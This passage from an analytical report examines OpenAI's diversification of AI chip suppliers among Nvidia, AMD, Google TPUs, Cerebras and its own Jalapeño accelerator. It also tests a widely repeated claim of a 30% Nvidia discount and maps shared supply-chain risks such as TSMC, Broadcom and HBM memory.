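Altman had good reason to say this whether or not it was true, because OpenAI needed Nvidia's chips and hoped Nvidia would invest. But OpenAI's later actions support Altman's account. After signing with AMD, it agreed to use 5 gigawatts of Vera Rubin and leased the Nvidia campus in Ohio.

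OpenAI might have bought even more from Nvidia if it had not signed with AMD. When chips are scarce, as they were in August according to Nvidia's filing, AMD's chips give OpenAI computing capacity it couldn't otherwise get. They displace Nvidia's chips when electricity is scarce, because they use power that OpenAI could otherwise have used for Nvidia's.

OpenAI's contracts mostly keep AMD and Nvidia from competing for the same sites. TensorWave uses only AMD's chips, so its 457 megawatts were never available to Nvidia, and the Ohio campus is largely closed to AMD. The two companies are more likely to compete at sites run by Microsoft and Oracle, which have racks from both.

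If the chip shortage ended, AMD's chips would compete with Nvidia's for OpenAI's budget. OpenAI could then cut its optional AMD purchases or order less from Nvidia. Its statements from 2025 are weak evidence of what it would do, because it made them when it was short of computing power.

#### Can OpenAI move its work?

With enough engineering, OpenAI can move much of its inference off Nvidia's chips. It showed this in February 2026 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a fast coding model that ran on Cerebras's wafer-sized processors, which are far less like Nvidia's GPUs than AMD's are. AMD's GPUs should be easier to move to because Triton and PyTorch already support them.

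But developers also shape their models around the hardware they expect to use. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, the research firm's founder, gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It sized the parts of its models for Nvidia's Hopper chips, so they run poorly on Google's TPUs. A model that OpenAI designs around Vera Rubin's memory and network may likewise run poorly on Helios, even when all the software works.

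Training is harder to move than inference because thousands of chips have to work on one job for weeks. Anthropic has shown that a lab can do it. It trained Claude Opus 4.5 on several kinds of hardware, including TPUs, according to *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025). But Anthropic had hired former Google engineers who knew TPUs well. OpenAI has announced no comparable training run on AMD's chips, and Altman wrote in his post about the deal of using them "to serve our users," which means inference.

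OpenAI is also limited in where it can rent AMD's chips. Patel and colleagues named seven cloud companies with investments from Nvidia, including CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda, and wrote that these had a strong incentive to avoid competing chips. Crusoe announced a large purchase of AMD chips in 2025, so their description of AMD's GPUs as "off limits" at these companies is too sweeping. But Nvidia's investments may help explain why the first specialist cloud that OpenAI and AMD named was TensorWave, which has no Nvidia business to protect.

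### Did a Google deal win OpenAI a 30% discount?

According to a widely repeated claim, OpenAI got Nvidia's chips 30% cheaper because it could have bought from Google instead. If that were true, it would be strong evidence that having a second supplier saves a buyer money even before it uses any of that supplier's chips.

In *TPUv7*, which SemiAnalysis published on 28 November 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that OpenAI hadn't deployed a single TPU but had "already saved ~30% on their entire lab wide NVIDIA fleet." They took the figure from their own model of the total cost of owning and running AI chips, not from an invoice, contract or statement by OpenAI or Nvidia.

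In the same article they argued that Nvidia was protecting its position at the leading labs by "offering equity investment rather than cutting prices." The 30% therefore seems to be Nvidia's planned investment, counted as a discount on the chips.

A simple calculation gives nearly the same figure. The planned investment was $10 billion per gigawatt, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had put the value of Nvidia's products in a gigawatt data center at roughly $35 billion:

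$10 billion / $35 billion = 29%

The claim changed as others repeated it. The Decoder's *The mere existence of Google TPUs reportedly saved OpenAI 30%* reported that OpenAI had "negotiated a roughly 30 percent discount" by threatening to switch, which sounds like a price cut. TBPN Digest's *Dylan Patel on Google's TPU going external* (2025), a summary of an interview, attributed the discount to OpenAI's stake in Nvidia, but it was Nvidia that planned to buy shares in OpenAI.

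#### How strong the evidence is

The evidence for a 30% price cut is very weak, for several reasons.

Nvidia's investment in OpenAI differs from a discount on chips because Nvidia receives shares in return, which reduces the existing owners' stake in the company. OpenAI gains only to the extent that Nvidia pays more than the shares are worth or provides money that others wouldn't.

Most of the investment also never happened in the form SemiAnalysis modeled. The $30 billion stake comes to $3 billion per gigawatt over the original 10 gigawatts, or about 9% of the same chip cost. Over the 5 gigawatts of Vera Rubin, it comes to 17% of that cost.

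It is also unclear how much Google influenced Nvidia's decision to invest. Nvidia had other reasons, such as helping a very large customer pay for its chips.

Nvidia's accounts show no general price cut. Its gross margin was 75.0% in the quarter that ended in July 2026, up from 72.4% a year earlier. If Nvidia had cut all its prices by 30% without reducing its costs, a 75% margin would have dropped to about 64%. A discount for OpenAI alone would be much harder to see. If the chips OpenAI used made up a tenth of Nvidia's sales, a 30% discount on them would lower the overall margin by only about one percentage point.

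The accounts therefore don't rule out a private discount. But OpenAI gets most of its Nvidia chips through cloud companies, so those companies would have had to pass the discount on. By November 2026, rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for the next fiscal year, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). That gave little reason to expect cheaper chips.

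#### What bargaining has brought OpenAI

It is still plausible that alternatives to Nvidia strengthen OpenAI's position. In September 2026 SemiAnalysis published independent tests in which Google's Ironwood TPU delivered up to 50% more inference performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300. The B200 and B300 belong to the generation before Vera Rubin, so Google's advantage over Nvidia's newest systems may be smaller or gone. Even so, Ironwood is good enough for OpenAI to use in a negotiation.

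OpenAI's clearest gains from its suppliers have been shares, investment and credit support. AMD promised OpenAI stock worth about $26 billion at AMD's share price before the two companies signed their deal. Nvidia bought a stake in OpenAI and guaranteed its rent.

AMD gave OpenAI shares to win its business, which is good evidence that competition between chipmakers can benefit OpenAI. Nvidia's guarantee is weaker evidence, because Nvidia might have given it even without competition from AMD. Nvidia says in its filing that AI developers lack the credit to secure long-term sites, which would limit its own sales. However, Nvidia obtained exclusivity in return for the guarantee, and it would have had little reason to ask for that if OpenAI had no alternative supplier.

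### What would happen if a supplier failed

Installed chips keep working if their maker stops delivering new ones, so a failure at Nvidia would threaten OpenAI's growth long before it affected ChatGPT. The exception would be a serious defect or security flaw in chips already running, which could force OpenAI to shut some of them down. AMD's small installed base could replace only a tiny part of the lost capacity.

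AMD would help more if Nvidia delayed new deliveries. During a six-month delay, OpenAI could still add several hundred megawatts of AMD chips in 2027, but probably not much more than planned, because AMD's own supply was tight.

Buying from several suppliers doesn't protect OpenAI from a problem that affects many of them at once. TSMC makes the main AI chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Cerebras, and OpenAI planned to use it for its custom accelerator as well. An earthquake, a blockade or a long power cut in Taiwan would affect nearly all of OpenAI's suppliers.

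| Problem | Nvidia | AMD | OpenAI's custom accelerator | Cerebras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw or delay in Nvidia's chips | Affected | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected |
| Trouble at Broadcom | Little effect | Affected (switches for Helios) | Affected | Little effect |
| Shortage of HBM | Affected | Affected | Probably affected | Not affected |
| Shortage of advanced packaging | Affected | Affected | Probably affected | Little effect |
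| TSMC stops production | Affected | Affected | Affected | Affected |
| Shortage of electricity or buildings | Affected | Affected | Affected | Affected |

OpenAI's alternatives to Nvidia share a dependence on Broadcom that is easy to overlook. Broadcom supplies the switches in AMD's Helios rack, helps OpenAI develop its custom accelerator and has long helped Google with its TPUs. Problems at Broadcom could therefore delay all three.

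Cerebras is the most independent of the four for memory, because it puts memory on the same wafer as the processor and needs no HBM. But OpenAI's contract with Cerebras covers only 750 megawatts, and the chip's small memory capacity suits it better to fast answers than to general use.

#### Competition for the same factories

Because AMD and Nvidia share suppliers, AMD's output also depends partly on what Nvidia buys. In the quarter ending in late July 2026, Nvidia raised its commitments for supplies and manufacturing capacity from $119 billion to $279 billion. The money was mainly for memory and manufacturing facilities, and most of it was due within about two and a half years. Shilov reported that Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion by November.

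SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the world's HBM, and each of AMD's Helios racks needs 864 stacks of it. If Nvidia reserves much of their output, AMD has to pay more or wait. Nvidia could therefore unintentionally slow OpenAI's second chip supplier by securing enough memory for itself. The reservations might also encourage memory makers to build more factories, which would help AMD, but that takes years.

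OpenAI may be trying to widen its options further down the supply chain. *OpenAI Picked Broadcom for Its First Custom AI Chip* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed a chip partnership with Samsung in September 2026. Samsung makes HBM and manufactures chips for other companies, so it could in principle reduce OpenAI's dependence on both TSMC and the other memory makers, whereas adding AMD reduces neither.

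Electricity is the hardest shared limit to avoid. OpenAI can order chips from five companies, but the chips all need sites with power and cooling. A supplier that provides its own sites, as TensorWave has promised to, therefore does more for OpenAI's resilience than one that only delivers racks.

### OpenAI's own chip could displace AMD

OpenAI's custom accelerator, Jalapeño, could reduce the company's dependence on Nvidia more than AMD does. It could also displace some AMD chips, because OpenAI designed it with Broadcom for inference, the same work for which it wants AMD's chips.

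OpenAI says its Jalapeño inference chip does up to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt as the systems OpenAI compared it with, and that the design took nine months from start to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory (Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Built an Nvidia-Beating Inference Chip in Nine Months*). In August 2026, SemiAnalysis found that Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt than Nvidia's Vera Rubin. The Nvidia results used multi-token prediction, which speeds up a model by letting it guess several tokens at once. Jalapeño's results did not, so its lead could be larger if both systems used it.

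In a data center with 100 megawatts for chips, a system with 1.9 times the output per watt could do work that would take the other system 190 megawatts. AMD claims only a small lead over Vera Rubin in tokens per chip, and its racks use a lot of electricity. Jalapeño may therefore beat the MI455X by a wide margin on the models it was designed for, although a chip that does well in a test can still be hard to produce and run by the thousand.

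If OpenAI had more chips on order than it could use, AMD's would be among the easiest to give up. OpenAI doesn't have to buy the last five gigawatts of AMD chips, whereas its Ohio leases tie it to Nvidia for two decades. Its 10-gigawatt deal with Broadcom wasn't binding when announced either, but OpenAI has already spent money and engineers' time on the design.

AMD still has several advantages. Its GPUs can both train and run models, can adapt to a new kind of model that Jalapeño might handle badly, and are shipping in volume. Most importantly, if OpenAI stopped buying, it would lose AMD shares worth perhaps $12 billion per gigawatt at the late-November price. Provided AMD's stock stayed high enough to meet the targets, Jalapeño would have to save OpenAI a great deal of money to outweigh that loss.

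#### The EPYC order

AMD will also earn money from Jalapeño because it supplies the host processors, which Kovar identified as EPYC Turin. These are ordinary server processors that start the AI program, prepare the data and pass the heavy calculations to the accelerators.

The order shows that OpenAI's relationship with AMD extends beyond GPUs, and that even OpenAI's own chip relies on an outside supplier. It also means that the business doesn't go to Nvidia, which sells its own host processor, Vera, with its Rubin chips.

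But hosts are a poor substitute for GPU sales. A Helios rack has 18 host processors. If a rack of Jalapeño chips had the same number and AMD charged about $15,000 for each, close to the launch price of its top Turin model, AMD would receive

18 × $15,000 = $270,000

or around 5% of the reported price of a Helios rack. OpenAI would have to install about 20 racks of its own chips for AMD to make up the revenue from one lost Helios rack. The host order also doesn't appear to count toward the warrant, which rewards purchases of Instinct GPUs.
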